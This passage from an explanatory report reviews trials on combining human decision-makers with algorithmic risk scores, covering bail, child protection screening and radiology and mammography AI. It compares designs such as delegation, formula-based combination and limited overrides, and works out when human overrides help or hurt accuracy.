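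That leaves the 10 people from whom only the judge demanded cash. Let *u* be the number of them who would have reoffended on a signature bond. The PSA alone would have made *u* false negatives, and the judge made 10 − *u* false positives. Altogether, the PSA would have made 2 + *u* more false positives than the judge and *u* − 6 more false negatives. Since *u* could be anywhere from 0 to 10, the PSA would have made between 2 and 12 more false positives, and between 6 fewer and 4 more false negatives.

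The other half of the trial narrows the range. Suppose that in 100 cases with the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 68 of the 75 people for whom the PSA recommends them, and that 14 of the 68 reoffend and 54 don't. Because cases were assigned to the two groups at random, the 75 people in the table should also include at least 14 who would reoffend and 54 who wouldn't. The first row has only 13 who reoffended and 52 who didn't, so at least one person in the second row would have reoffended and at least two wouldn't have. That puts *u* between 1 and 8. The PSA alone would then make 3 to 10 more false positives, and anywhere from 5 fewer to 2 more false negatives.

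The real results had the same pattern after accounting for chance. Following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail clearly more often than the judge's decisions did, while the difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant.

### A harsher rule or a worse one?

In the example, the PSA's total errors could range from 2 fewer than the judge's to 12 more. The real trial also didn't show which made fewer errors overall, although the PSA alone did significantly worse for non-white defendants.

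Which one did better therefore depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated the comparison with many weights for the two errors and found that the judge did clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. By the cutoff formula from the bail example, someone with those values would demand cash only from people with at least a 64% risk. The trial does not clearly show which is better for a court with a 30% cutoff. The PSA alone did not clearly beat the judge at any weight tested. The paper's statement that replacing the judge "yields worse classification performance" is too broad, because the result depends on the weights.

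The comparison also doesn't hold the rate of cash bail fixed. When the PSA and the judge disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher. In the invented example, the PSA recommends cash bail for 25 people and the judge imposes it on 17. The PSA's extra false positives may therefore reflect strictness rather than poorer prediction. A better test of skill would raise the PSA's cutoff until it recommended cash bail as often as the judge imposed it. For anyone who strongly objects to needless bail, the Dane County result is good evidence that the recommendations were too harsh, but it is weak evidence that the judge was better at predicting crime.

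The researchers gave a language model, Llama 3, the facts behind each defendant's PSA and asked it to recommend cash bail or release. It also produced many more false positives than the judge in every group of defendants, and there was generally no significant difference in false negatives. Llama 3 is now an old model, and the result depends on how strict it was with one set of instructions.

Only one judge took part in the trial. About one judge in ten outperformed the algorithm in the study by Angelova and colleagues, so most judges could be worse than the PSA even if the Dane County judge really was better. The judge could also have learned from the scores and used that knowledge in cases without them, which would hide a benefit of the scores. The researchers used only first arrests, partly to make such influence between cases less likely. They had only about 40% of the trial's cases and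 present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

### A child protection trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a larger trial in one of Colorado's biggest counties, with 4,681 children and about 170 workers. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomised, family by family, whether the teams screening reports of child maltreatment could see the family's score. Families kept their assignment if they were reported again.

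The tool had the same lead designer as Allegheny County's and also gave scores from 1 to 20. It predicted foster care placement within two years. Unlike in Allegheny, no score triggered a default decision to investigate. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and used nothing from the new report. Its AUC was 0.76. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of placement, and a score of 20 meant 48%.

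Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning. They read the caller's report aloud, looked up the score if it was available, and talked until they agreed on a decision. Their notes mention the score in 73% of the cases where it was available, so they probably used it at least that often.

The researchers measured harm to children using hospital records from the whole state, which neither the teams nor the tool's designers had. Children whose teams could see the score went on to have about 13 injury admissions per 100 children, compared with 17 in the control group, a reduction of 21%. The 90% interval for the reduction is 2% to 39%, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, Grimon and Mills (2025) estimated a reduction of 29%.

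The main measure combined injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as visits for drug exposure or avoidable emergencies. This harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (*p* = 0.046). The share of children with the most extreme values fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%. Total hospital visits barely changed, so the lower index doesn't seem to be due to families seeking less care.

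These results call for some caution because the researchers had listed the six kinds of visit in advance but not how they would combine them, and they hadn't planned the analysis of extreme values. A simpler count of the relevant visits fell by 13%, with a *p*-value of 0.10. The tool's operators also made mistakes with the random assignment, so the researchers had to leave out 238 children. Another 80 moved from the control group to the score group during the trial. If all 80 are assumed to have had the lowest possible harm, the estimated fall in the index shrinks to 0.041 and is no longer statistically significant.

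### Which children the teams chose

Child protection teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they saw the score, and seeing a high score didn't make them more likely to investigate. In the control group, where teams didn't see the scores, they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores than those with low scores.

The teams had good reasons not to follow the score closely. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse by a family member, whatever the family's history. It prohibits an investigation when the allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect, even if the score is 20. Many high-scoring children had also been the subject of a recent investigation, so another might have added little.

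If the number of investigations and their relation to the score both stayed the same, the benefit must have come from somewhere else. Grimon and Mills used four tests to find out whether the teams had become better at choosing children within each level of the score:

| Measure | Without score | Change with score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later harm among children not investigated | 0.001 | −0.060 | 0.033 |
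| Investigated children found with injuries | 6.0% | +5.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Earlier harm of investigated children minus that of others (scores 16–20) | −0.240 | +0.258 | 0.131 |
| Predicted harm of investigated children minus that of others | −0.041 | +0.068 | 0.036 |

The first test is the most important. Before the teams met, the children in the two groups should have been in equal danger on average. An investigation couldn't have protected the children who weren't investigated, so if fewer of them later came to harm in the score group, the teams in that group had probably chosen safer children not to investigate.

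In the second test, investigators found injuries more often when the screening team had seen the score. The investigators didn't normally know the score themselves, so it probably hadn't made them search harder. The third test uses hospital visits from the six months before the report, which the teams couldn't see. Among high-scoring children, teams without the score tended to investigate those with *less* earlier harm, but teams with the score did not. The last test uses a statistical prediction of each child's later harm, based on family history, earlier hospital visits and basic facts about the report.

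Two of the four results are significant at the 5% level and two narrowly miss it. All four point in the same direction and they come from several sources of data, so together they support better selection as the explanation more strongly than any one of them would alone.

The results also imply that investigations protected children. About 70% of children weren't investigated, and harm among them fell by 0.06, which accounts for 0.042 of the overall fall of 0.05. Harm among the investigated children therefore didn't rise, although the teams were apparently choosing children in greater danger. If the first test is right, investigations must have prevented the additional harm expected in that group.

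### Attention to what the score leaves out

A score can affect decisions even when nobody follows its recommendation. Suppose a teacher reports that a boy has come to school hungry all week. Without a score, the team handling his case may spend much of its meeting searching through reports about his older brothers. With a score of 17, the team knows at once that the family has a long history with the agency and can ask what has changed, such as whether the mother has started drinking again or the father has moved out.

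Grimon and Mills think something like this happened, and looked for signs of it in the notes teams wrote during their discussions. A statistical model could predict from a note's topics whether the team had seen the score, but only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.55). When teams had the score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share with words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%. Discussions didn't become significantly shorter, so if the score saved the teams time, they probably spent it on other aspects of the case.

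This evidence is suggestive but limited. The list of words about time includes "past" and "previous", which may refer to the history that the score already summarises. A note may also mention siblings because the tool displayed a score for each child. More mentions of a subject don't prove that the team understood it better.

Grimon and Mills can't rule out that the score, whatever its value, worked as a reminder to think about the family's history. But in 11% of the cases assigned a score, the team tried to look it up and found it temporarily unavailable, and those children did no better than the control group. So opening the tool doesn't seem to have been enough to help, although the estimate for these children is imprecise.

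The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. The harm index fell by about 0.10 in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty, and by about the same amount in those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. It fell by about 0.31 in cases where the child had recently gone to hospital for a reason that can indicate maltreatment, and it hardly changed in other cases.

The children with recent hospital visits made up 16% of the sample, enough to account for almost the entire average benefit of 0.05. They also had much more harm to prevent. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons, because the visits happened before the team saw the score, whereas the score could have influenced the notes and the length of the discussion. (It didn't change how often either sign of complexity occurred, but it could have changed which cases showed it.)

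### A best case for the algorithm alone

The trial shows augmentation, because children did better when the teams had the score. To test for complementarity, Grimon and Mills also had to estimate what would have happened if the score alone had chosen whom to investigate. They built this estimate from the control group:

1. Rank the children by score and assume that the algorithm investigates the top 30%, the same share as the teams did.
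2. Where the algorithm and the team make the same decision, use the harm that the hospitals recorded.
3. Where only the team investigated, assume that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation.
4. Where only the algorithm would have investigated, subtract an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm, but never go below the lowest possible value.
5. Repeat the calculation with larger and smaller benefits.

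In an invented group of 100 children, suppose that each investigation by the algorithm would prevent one hospital visit for any child who had at least one:

| Who investigates | Children | Hospital visits recorded | Visits with algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Team only | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| Algorithm only | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Neither | 49 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 13 |

The six visits in the third row belong to four children, so the algorithm prevents four of them. The second row favours the algorithm because the calculation assumes that its investigations prevent harm and that the team's 21 investigations prevented none. The algorithm therefore can't do worse than the teams without the score. This is the best case for the algorithm unless some investigations harm children, since cancelling those would bring a further benefit that the calculation omits.

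Harm was lower with the teams that had the score than in this best case for the algorithm alone, as long as an investigation lowers the harm index by less than 1 standard deviation. A reduction of 1 standard deviation would be very large, about twice the difference in harm between children whom courts placed in foster care and other children. But the difference between the teams and the algorithm's best case wasn't statistically significant, so the claim in the paper's abstract that complementarity "would outperform algorithmic automation" is stronger than this result supports. Still, the teams did slightly better than an estimate designed to favour the algorithm, while in most of the earlier comparisons people with a score did worse than the algorithm alone.

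Grimon and Mills also asked whether teams should have followed the score slightly more often, for example by investigating every child with a score of 20. Among children with that score whom teams didn't investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, where teams couldn't see the score, but only about 0.1 above average where they could. A mandatory rule might therefore have helped the control group, but teams with the score were already identifying many of the endangered children, so the rule would have added investigations for little benefit.

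Following the algorithm alone would also have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the control teams did. Giving teams the score may have reduced a different disparity. Control teams investigated low-scoring Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children, and the gap nearly vanished when teams had the score. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the true change could be much smaller.

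### A trial in which decisions followed the score

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), officials responded more obviously to a score. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which child protection cases need closer scrutiny. Only some supervisors' cases came with a score in addition to the usual records.

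When the score was available, more of the children at the highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, and little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened. In Colorado, foster care placements and repeat reports did not change detectably.

Both trials suggest that a score can help children, but in different ways. The Northampton supervisors gave more help to the children the score rated most at risk, while the Colorado teams chose different children at each level of the score. Officials' agreement with a score is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps them.

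A drop in repeat reports is weaker evidence that children are safer than a drop in injuries is. Reports can fall because a child in foster care is away from the family that a neighbour might otherwise have reported, and more contact with services can also change how often people make reports. Baron and colleagues compared supervisors with and without a score, so a better result for those with it shows only that the score helped them, not that they decided better than the algorithm would have alone.

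Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a trial of a similar tool in another child protection agency. Grimon and Mills report that discussions were slightly shorter in that trial and investigation rates changed somewhat. But the pandemic disrupted the trial, and it was too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children.

### Why the teams may have done better than bail judges

The Colorado results look very different from the bail records, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm alone. No trial has varied the possible causes of this difference one at a time, so the explanations below are tentative.

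The Colorado score used only the family's background, and the workers knew this, so they could treat the caller's report as new information. This should make double counting less likely than it was for the radiologists, who looked at the same X-ray as the classifier. But limiting a score to history isn't enough by itself to make decisions more accurate. The PSA also relies heavily on a person's record, and it didn't make the Dane County judge more accurate.

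The caller's report also gives child protection workers unusually valuable information that the score lacks. It may describe a fresh injury or a loaded gun within a child's reach, and state law often makes it decisive. The bail judges too had facts that the score omitted, but some of these predicted little.

The Colorado workers also decided in teams and spent about 20 minutes on a report, whereas each bail judge decided alone. A group that has to agree may be more consistent than one person, and inconsistency was a large part of the low-skill judges' problem. The Colorado trial provides little support for this explanation. Larger teams seemed to benefit somewhat more from the score, but the difference could be due to chance, and team sizes were not random.

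The studies also measured success differently. In the bail study, the researchers evaluated both the algorithm and the judges on misconduct, which the score was designed to predict. In Colorado the score predicted foster care, but the researchers measured harm with hospital records. Children who are likely to enter foster care aren't always the ones an investigation would help most, especially if the agency already visits the family. If the researchers had measured success by foster care placements, the algorithm alone would probably have looked better, but the comparison would have been less useful for judging whether the teams kept children from getting hurt.

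## Tested ways to combine people and scores

In nearly all the studies so far, the person saw the score for every case and could override it freely. A court or hospital could instead choose which cases a person handles, how much her judgement counts, or when she sees the score. Researchers have tested several of these designs, some only by calculation from past cases.

### Sending each case to the person or the algorithm

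Under delegation, a rule sends each case either to the person or to the algorithm. The person decides her cases without seeing the score, so she can't double count it, and she can't override the algorithm's correct decisions on the other cases. But delegation gives up any gain from having two judgements of the same case.

Agarwal and colleagues used the data from their radiology experiment to work out which chest X-rays should go where. Their rule uses only the classifier's probability for a finding, and it picks the cheapest of three options: the classifier alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the classifier's prediction. The cost of each option is

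*m* × (expected decision loss) + (cost of the radiologist's time)

where *m* is the cost in dollars of missing a disease. The decision loss counts a missed disease as 1 and a false alarm as about one half, a ratio the researchers inferred from the participants' own treatment recommendations. A radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and the classifier's costs nothing.

Suppose a radiologist charges $10 per case and a missed disease costs *m* dollars. When the classifier predicts a 40% chance of disease, its decisions have an expected loss of 0.20*m*, and the radiologist's have an expected loss of 0.15*m*. Using the radiologist reduces the expected loss by 0.05*m*, which is more than her fee if *m* is above $200. If the classifier has the lower expected loss when it predicts a 3% chance, it should decide those cases whatever *m* is.

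For cloudy areas in the lungs, the classifier should decide almost every case alone if a missed disease costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the rule sends more cases to radiologists, up to 51%, mostly without showing them the classifier's prediction. It leaves many of the others to the classifier because, when the predicted probability of a finding is near zero, the classifier is more accurate than a radiologist who sees its prediction.

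If radiologists were ideal Bayesian reasoners, the best rule would be to show them the prediction in many more cases. Delegation therefore compensates for the mistakes people make when using a score, and it would be much less attractive if radiologists learned to avoid them.

A radiologist working alone took 2.8 minutes per patient, and her decision loss was equal to about 12.4 missed diseases per 100 cases. The most accurate form of delegation had a lower loss and saved $4.90 of her time per patient. But no radiologist has worked under this rule, and the researchers calculated its results from existing readings, one finding at a time. In practice, a radiologist must look at the X-ray if even one finding is uncertain, so the hospital would save less. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they receive only the hard ones.

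A test on past mammograms gave a more favourable result. According to Health Imaging, the AI system refers a mammogram to a radiologist when it isn't sure enough to rule out anything suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that the AI alone caught 84.6% of cancers and cleared 91.3% of healthy women. The average radiologist did better on both measures, at 87.2% and 93.4%, and the combination did best, at 89.8% and 94.4%.

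The combined system achieved complementarity on both kinds of error, even though the AI was less accurate than the radiologists overall. The AI could still have been more accurate on the mammograms it classified with high confidence. However, the radiologists in the combined system also had AI help with the referred cases, so delegation may not account for all of the improvement. One of the study's lead researchers worked for Vara, the company behind the system.

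### Breast screening with one reader or two

A milder design uses the algorithm's score to set how many people look at a case. Most European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. About 90% of mammograms were read by only one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

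The trial randomly assigned women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. The counts below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last row is the exception and comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
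|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than under double reading. Recalls rose by about 8%, which could be due to chance, and false positives barely changed. About 30% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 26% under double reading, so the extra cancers didn't come just from recalling more women.

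Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They are the best available check on what the radiologists missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is an 18% increase, below the 20% the researchers had planned to accept, so the trial met its aim. This is good evidence that using one reader for most women did no serious harm, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

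The reported rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity was calculated by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers, which gives 262 of 355 without AI and 338 of 420 with it. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance may explain some of the difference. Some of the extra cancers are probably ones that double reading would have found at a later round, and finding them early may help. Others might never have made the woman ill. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 23 were in situ (they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue), though about half of those were of a more dangerous grade.

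MASAI changed both the number of readers and what they saw, so its results can't separate the benefit of sorting the images from the benefit of showing readers the scores and marks. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether readers and the AI together do better than either does alone.

A Spanish trial with 31,301 women went further and let the AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them (*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, 2026). Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Every mammogram also went through ordinary double reading, so the trial could count cancers in mammograms the AI had cleared. Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower with the AI strategy, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

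But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial couldn't show that the increase stayed within its acceptable limit. The number of cancers found rose by almost the same proportion, so the Spanish strategy may have found more cancers partly by recalling women more readily. Both increases occurred mainly with ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, neither rate changed much.

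AI could save radiologists a similar amount of work on chest X-rays. In the studies pooled by *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, AI could clear an average of 42% of images without a radiologist, with an average sensitivity of 97.8%.

These designs fail if the algorithm assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found an average AUC of 0.89 for AI alone, but they estimate that the AUC in a new setting could range from 0.73 to 0.96. A cutoff that safely clears images in one programme may therefore miss cancers in another. They recommend testing a system locally before using it, and conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort images, but not to replace radiologists.

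### Using the person's judgement as an input to a formula

A formula can combine a person's prediction with an algorithm's score, so the person doesn't have to weigh them. She records her prediction before she sees the score. A statistical model fitted to past cases then estimates how much her prediction adds to what the score already predicts. This avoids counting the same information twice and prevents her from giving her own impression more weight in some cases than in others.

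In an invented court, the records cover 200 released defendants, each with a score of 40% or 10% and a prediction from the judge:

| Score | Judge's prediction | Defendants | Missed court | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Will miss court | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| 40% | Will appear | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| 10% | Will miss court | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 10% | Will appear | 80 | 8 | 10% |

The judge can tell riskier defendants from safer ones among those with a score of 40%, but not among those with a score of 10%. Applying the formula with a 30% cutoff therefore means detaining only the 50 people in the top row.

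That cutoff fits a court that counts a needless detention as 3 units of harm and a missed date as 7. Using the score alone, the court would detain everyone with a 40% score, resulting in 60 needless detentions and 10 missed dates, or 250 units. Acting on the judge's predictions would result in 40 needless detentions and 20 missed dates, or 260 units, slightly worse than the score. With the formula, there would be 22 of each, or 220 units. The formula does best because it uses the judge's opinion only where it has been informative.

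Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a general version of this method. They first choose a class of models, such as all linear formulas. They then divide the cases into groups within which no model in that class has much power to predict the outcome. Within each group, they fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement. They prove that the average squared error in a group is then lower than that of any model in the class by at least

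4 × (covariance of the expert's prediction and the outcome)²

apart from a small allowance for groups in which the models still have some predictive power. If the expert's prediction is unrelated to the outcome, the formula gives it no weight.

In the 40% group above, the judge's prediction counts as 1 for "will miss court" and 0 for "will appear". The covariance is the share of defendants she correctly predicted would miss court, minus the product of the share she predicted would miss and the share who did, or 0.28 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08. The squared error falls by 4 × 0.08², or 0.0256, from 0.24 to about 0.21. In the 10% group the covariance is zero, so the squared error stays the same.

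The three researchers applied the method to X-rays of possibly collapsed lungs and found that physicians were no more accurate than the algorithms on average. For nearly 30% of patients, though, the physicians' judgement could improve the prediction, and the method could identify these patients in advance. Human judgement also added a lot where several algorithms agreed. Delegating cases to algorithms because they agree is therefore risky, since they can all miss something that a person would notice.

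An agency can check whether its staff know anything useful before it builds such a formula. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) pair cases with nearly the same recorded facts. They repeatedly swap the expert's decisions within randomly chosen pairs and count how often the swapped decisions fit the outcomes as well as the real ones did. If the swapped decisions rarely do, the expert was probably using something outside the recorded facts.

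Suppose ten pairs of patients came to a doctor, and the two patients in each pair had identical records. In each pair, one patient needed a hospital bed, and the doctor admitted one of the two. If she knew nothing beyond the records, she would choose correctly in about five pairs, and in nine or more only about 1% of the time. Nine correct choices would therefore be good evidence that she knew something that wasn't in the records.

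In an emergency department, this test gave strong evidence that doctors' decisions to admit patients with stomach or gut bleeding contained information that a standard risk score lacked. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, so a hospital that compared only accuracy might have concluded that the doctors had nothing to add.

The test doesn't show how useful the extra information is, or whether doctors would still use it well after seeing the score. A formula also needs outcomes for the cases it learns from, and a court doesn't have them for the people it detains. The formula may make errors if the experts change their behaviour, for instance if a judge who knows that it discounts her opinion starts to exaggerate that opinion. It also saves no time, because someone still has to examine every case.

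A single prediction can't convey a rare but decisive fact, such as the defendant being in hospital on the day of his hearing. Alur, Raghavan and Shah show that their approach also works with written notes, but a formula needs many examples to learn what such notes mean.

### Limiting overrides

Where the law requires a person to decide, an agency can still limit when that person overrides the score, for example by requiring a reason. This should discourage overrides based on a vague impression, such as the judge's 14 in the earlier example, which reduced accuracy by more than the 6 based on important facts had raised it.

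Some agencies already ask for reasons, but there is little evidence on whether this helps. Allegheny County's supervisors had to document why they overrode a mandatory screen-in, yet they still overrode the label for about a fifth of the children who had it. Kentucky's judges had to write only a few words to give their reasons. Both places introduced the requirement alongside other changes, so its separate effect is unknown. Requiring a reason probably changes little if people can give the same one, such as "flight risk", in any case.

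An agency can also let people override the score only for obvious errors. Peng and colleagues found a guarantee for only this form of collaboration, and it holds only if people are never wrong when they feel certain. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a study that used a similar rule for the 1% of women the AI rated at highest risk. The clinic recalled these women unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive.

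The GEMINI study used AI to check radiologists' decisions after they had made them (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers looked again at the areas it had marked. The AI could therefore lead readers to a cancer that had been missed but couldn't cause them to drop a correct recall. This design can't remove false positives, and it adds work.

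Another option is to let only people with a good record override the score, but it is hard to tell skill from luck. Suppose a court has 60 judges, of whom 6 are right in 60% of their overrides and 54 are right in only 40%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, only the 6 should have the power to override. The court looks at each judge's last 20 overrides and grants that power to anyone who was right in at least 12.

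On average, between three and four of the good judges would pass, along with about three of the others. Nearly half of the judges allowed to override would therefore make decisions worse. If the court instead checked 150 overrides per judge and required more than half to be right, almost all of the good judges would pass, and usually none of the others would.

Individual records are rarely enough to show which judges are more skilled at overriding scores, even though split-sample results from the mid-Atlantic bail court suggest that some are. A judge who overrides one score in five needs 750 cases to produce 150 overrides, and the 62 judges in the study of that court averaged about 610 cases each over three and a half years. The court also learns the outcome of an override only when the judge released the defendant.

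A court might learn faster by grouping judges' overrides by reason. If 60 judges each release five people because a relative has promised to drive them to their hearing, the court has 300 cases with known outcomes. It could then tell all its judges how well that promise predicts whether someone will appear.

### Feedback and training

Feedback after each decision could help people learn when to trust the score and when to trust themselves. The August 2026 version of the study by Berger and colleagues gives more detail on how feedback was related to performance in the laboratory experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. As before, *g* compares people using the AI with whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI.

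| Experimental conditions | Results | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations had no clear effect on average in the original meta-analysis. These figures suggest this may be because explanations mislead people who never find out whether the AI was right and help those who do. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

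The evidence is weak, however. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it randomly. Studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways, such as easier tasks, although the direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time. The intervals for both feedback rows include zero, so even with feedback the data don't clearly show complementarity.

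In three studies for which the researchers also had records of individual decisions, participants learned over time to side with an AI that was more accurate than they were, as long as the task gave them useful clues about when to do so. Learning to defer brings people closer to the AI's accuracy, but to exceed it they have to learn which of its answers are wrong. That takes much longer, because they learn this only from cases where they disagree with the AI. Someone who disagrees with a score in a fifth of 30 cases has six examples to learn from.

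Two studies described earlier give little reason to expect quick gains. The benefit of the video about decision rules didn't last, and the radiologists who read prostate scans didn't clearly improve after seeing their own results.

Feedback works best when it is quick and accurate, but call screeners and bail judges rarely get feedback like that. Even if a court told a judge every known outcome, she would learn which defendants missed court dates but not which detentions were needless, so she might become harsher without becoming more accurate.

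### Choosing when to show the score

Some designs ask people for their own judgement before showing them the score. This should stop them from settling on the score's answer before they have looked at the case, but it might also make them reluctant to abandon their own. Agarwal and colleagues used this order with some of their radiologists and found no evidence that it affected the quality of the diagnoses. Green and Chen's participants still did worse than the algorithm alone with this order. The main benefit of this design may be that it records people's unaided predictions, which a formula needs if it is to combine them with the score.

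A hospital could also show the prediction only when it is likely to help. In the radiology experiment, that would mean showing predictions below 20% and hiding those in the middle of the range.

For predictions below 20%, the classifier alone did better still. Hiding some predictions therefore makes most sense where the law or the hospital requires a radiologist to make every diagnosis. Otherwise, delegation would do better. A radiologist who knows the rule can also infer from a hidden prediction that the classifier was unsure. The participants in the experiment didn't have this clue, so their results may not apply to radiologists who do.

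McLaughlin and Spiess give a different reason for withholding recommendations, which is that people may follow them to avoid blame. In the earlier example, a recommendation to release a defendant raised a judge's cutoff from 30% to 46%. If she hears something in court that puts a defendant's risk at 40%, she will release him if the algorithm recommended it and otherwise detain him. A court that agrees with the 30% cutoff should therefore withhold the recommendation in the kinds of case where judges often learn such facts. But the court would need to know which kinds those are. The argument is also theoretical.

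### What each design requires

The designs differ in what an organisation has to know before it can use them:

| Design | Information needed | Evidence | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Accuracy of the person and the algorithm at each level of the score | Calculation from an experiment (Agarwal and colleagues) and a paired trial in Spain | Many similar cases, some of which the law lets an algorithm decide |
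| One reader or two | Accuracy of the score in the local population | Large randomised trial (Gommers and colleagues) | Screening that normally uses two readers |
| Judgement as an input to a formula | The person's unaided predictions, with outcomes | Analysis of past X-rays (Alur and colleagues) | Diagnosis with later confirmation |
| Limited overrides | Which errors are obvious, or whose overrides succeed | Mostly theory (Peng and colleagues) | Decisions that a person must make by law |
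| Feedback | Prompt outcomes for most cases | Comparisons between experiments (Berger and colleagues) | Diagnosis with quick test results |
| Selective display | Score levels at which the score helps | Results by score level in one experiment (Agarwal and colleagues) | Decisions that a person must make, with a score available |

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening, where thousands of similar images arrive every week and most missed cancers are eventually found. A bail court has much less information about its mistakes. It could collect some with little effort by having judges write down their own estimate of the risk before they see the score. The court could then test, at least among the people it releases, whether its judges know something the score leaves out.

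## What improving algorithms change for human oversight

As an algorithm becomes more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions that she might wrongly change. If the algorithm's accuracy is *a*, her overrides raise accuracy only if the share of errors she corrects, divided by the share of correct decisions she wrongly changes, is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). Even if she corrects every error, her overrides lower accuracy if she wrongly changes more than (1 − *a*)/*a* of the correct decisions.

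| Algorithm's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Limit on correct decisions spoiled if she catches every error | Limit if she catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The judge in an earlier example corrected 35% of the algorithm's errors and spoiled 16% of its correct decisions. At those rates, she would raise the accuracy of an algorithm that is right less than about 68% of the time, but she would lower the accuracy of an 80% algorithm to 74% and that of a 99% algorithm to about 83%. Her decisions still get better as the algorithm improves, but the gap between her and the algorithm alone grows from 6 points to 16.

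She would probably override a better algorithm less often, as the radiologists who used the blood-clot program learned to do. But if she corrected 35% of the 99% algorithm's errors, she could wrongly override only about one in 280 of its correct decisions before she became less accurate than the algorithm alone.

### Costs, new populations and shared faults

These limits assume that every error is equally bad. Suppose an algorithm clears 1,000 chest X-rays, 10 of which show cancer, and a hospital considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as a needless follow-up scan. A reviewer who catches all 10 cancers can order up to 200 needless scans without doing net harm. That is 20% of the healthy patients, compared with 1% if both errors were equally bad. However, a hospital with those values should first lower the algorithm's cutoff, which might catch some of the same cancers with fewer needless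 scans.

The algorithm may also be less accurate in a new place or a later year. If its accuracy falls from 99% to 90% because a hospital's patients are older than those in the original test, the limit rises from 1% to 11%. The hospital won't know this unless it measures accuracy on its own patients.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether errors come in bursts. For example, an agency might score 1,000 cases a week. The score is right 99.5% of the time for 51 weeks, but in the remaining week a database fault makes it wrong in half of all cases. Its accuracy over the year is still 98.5%, yet two thirds of the year's errors happen in that one week.

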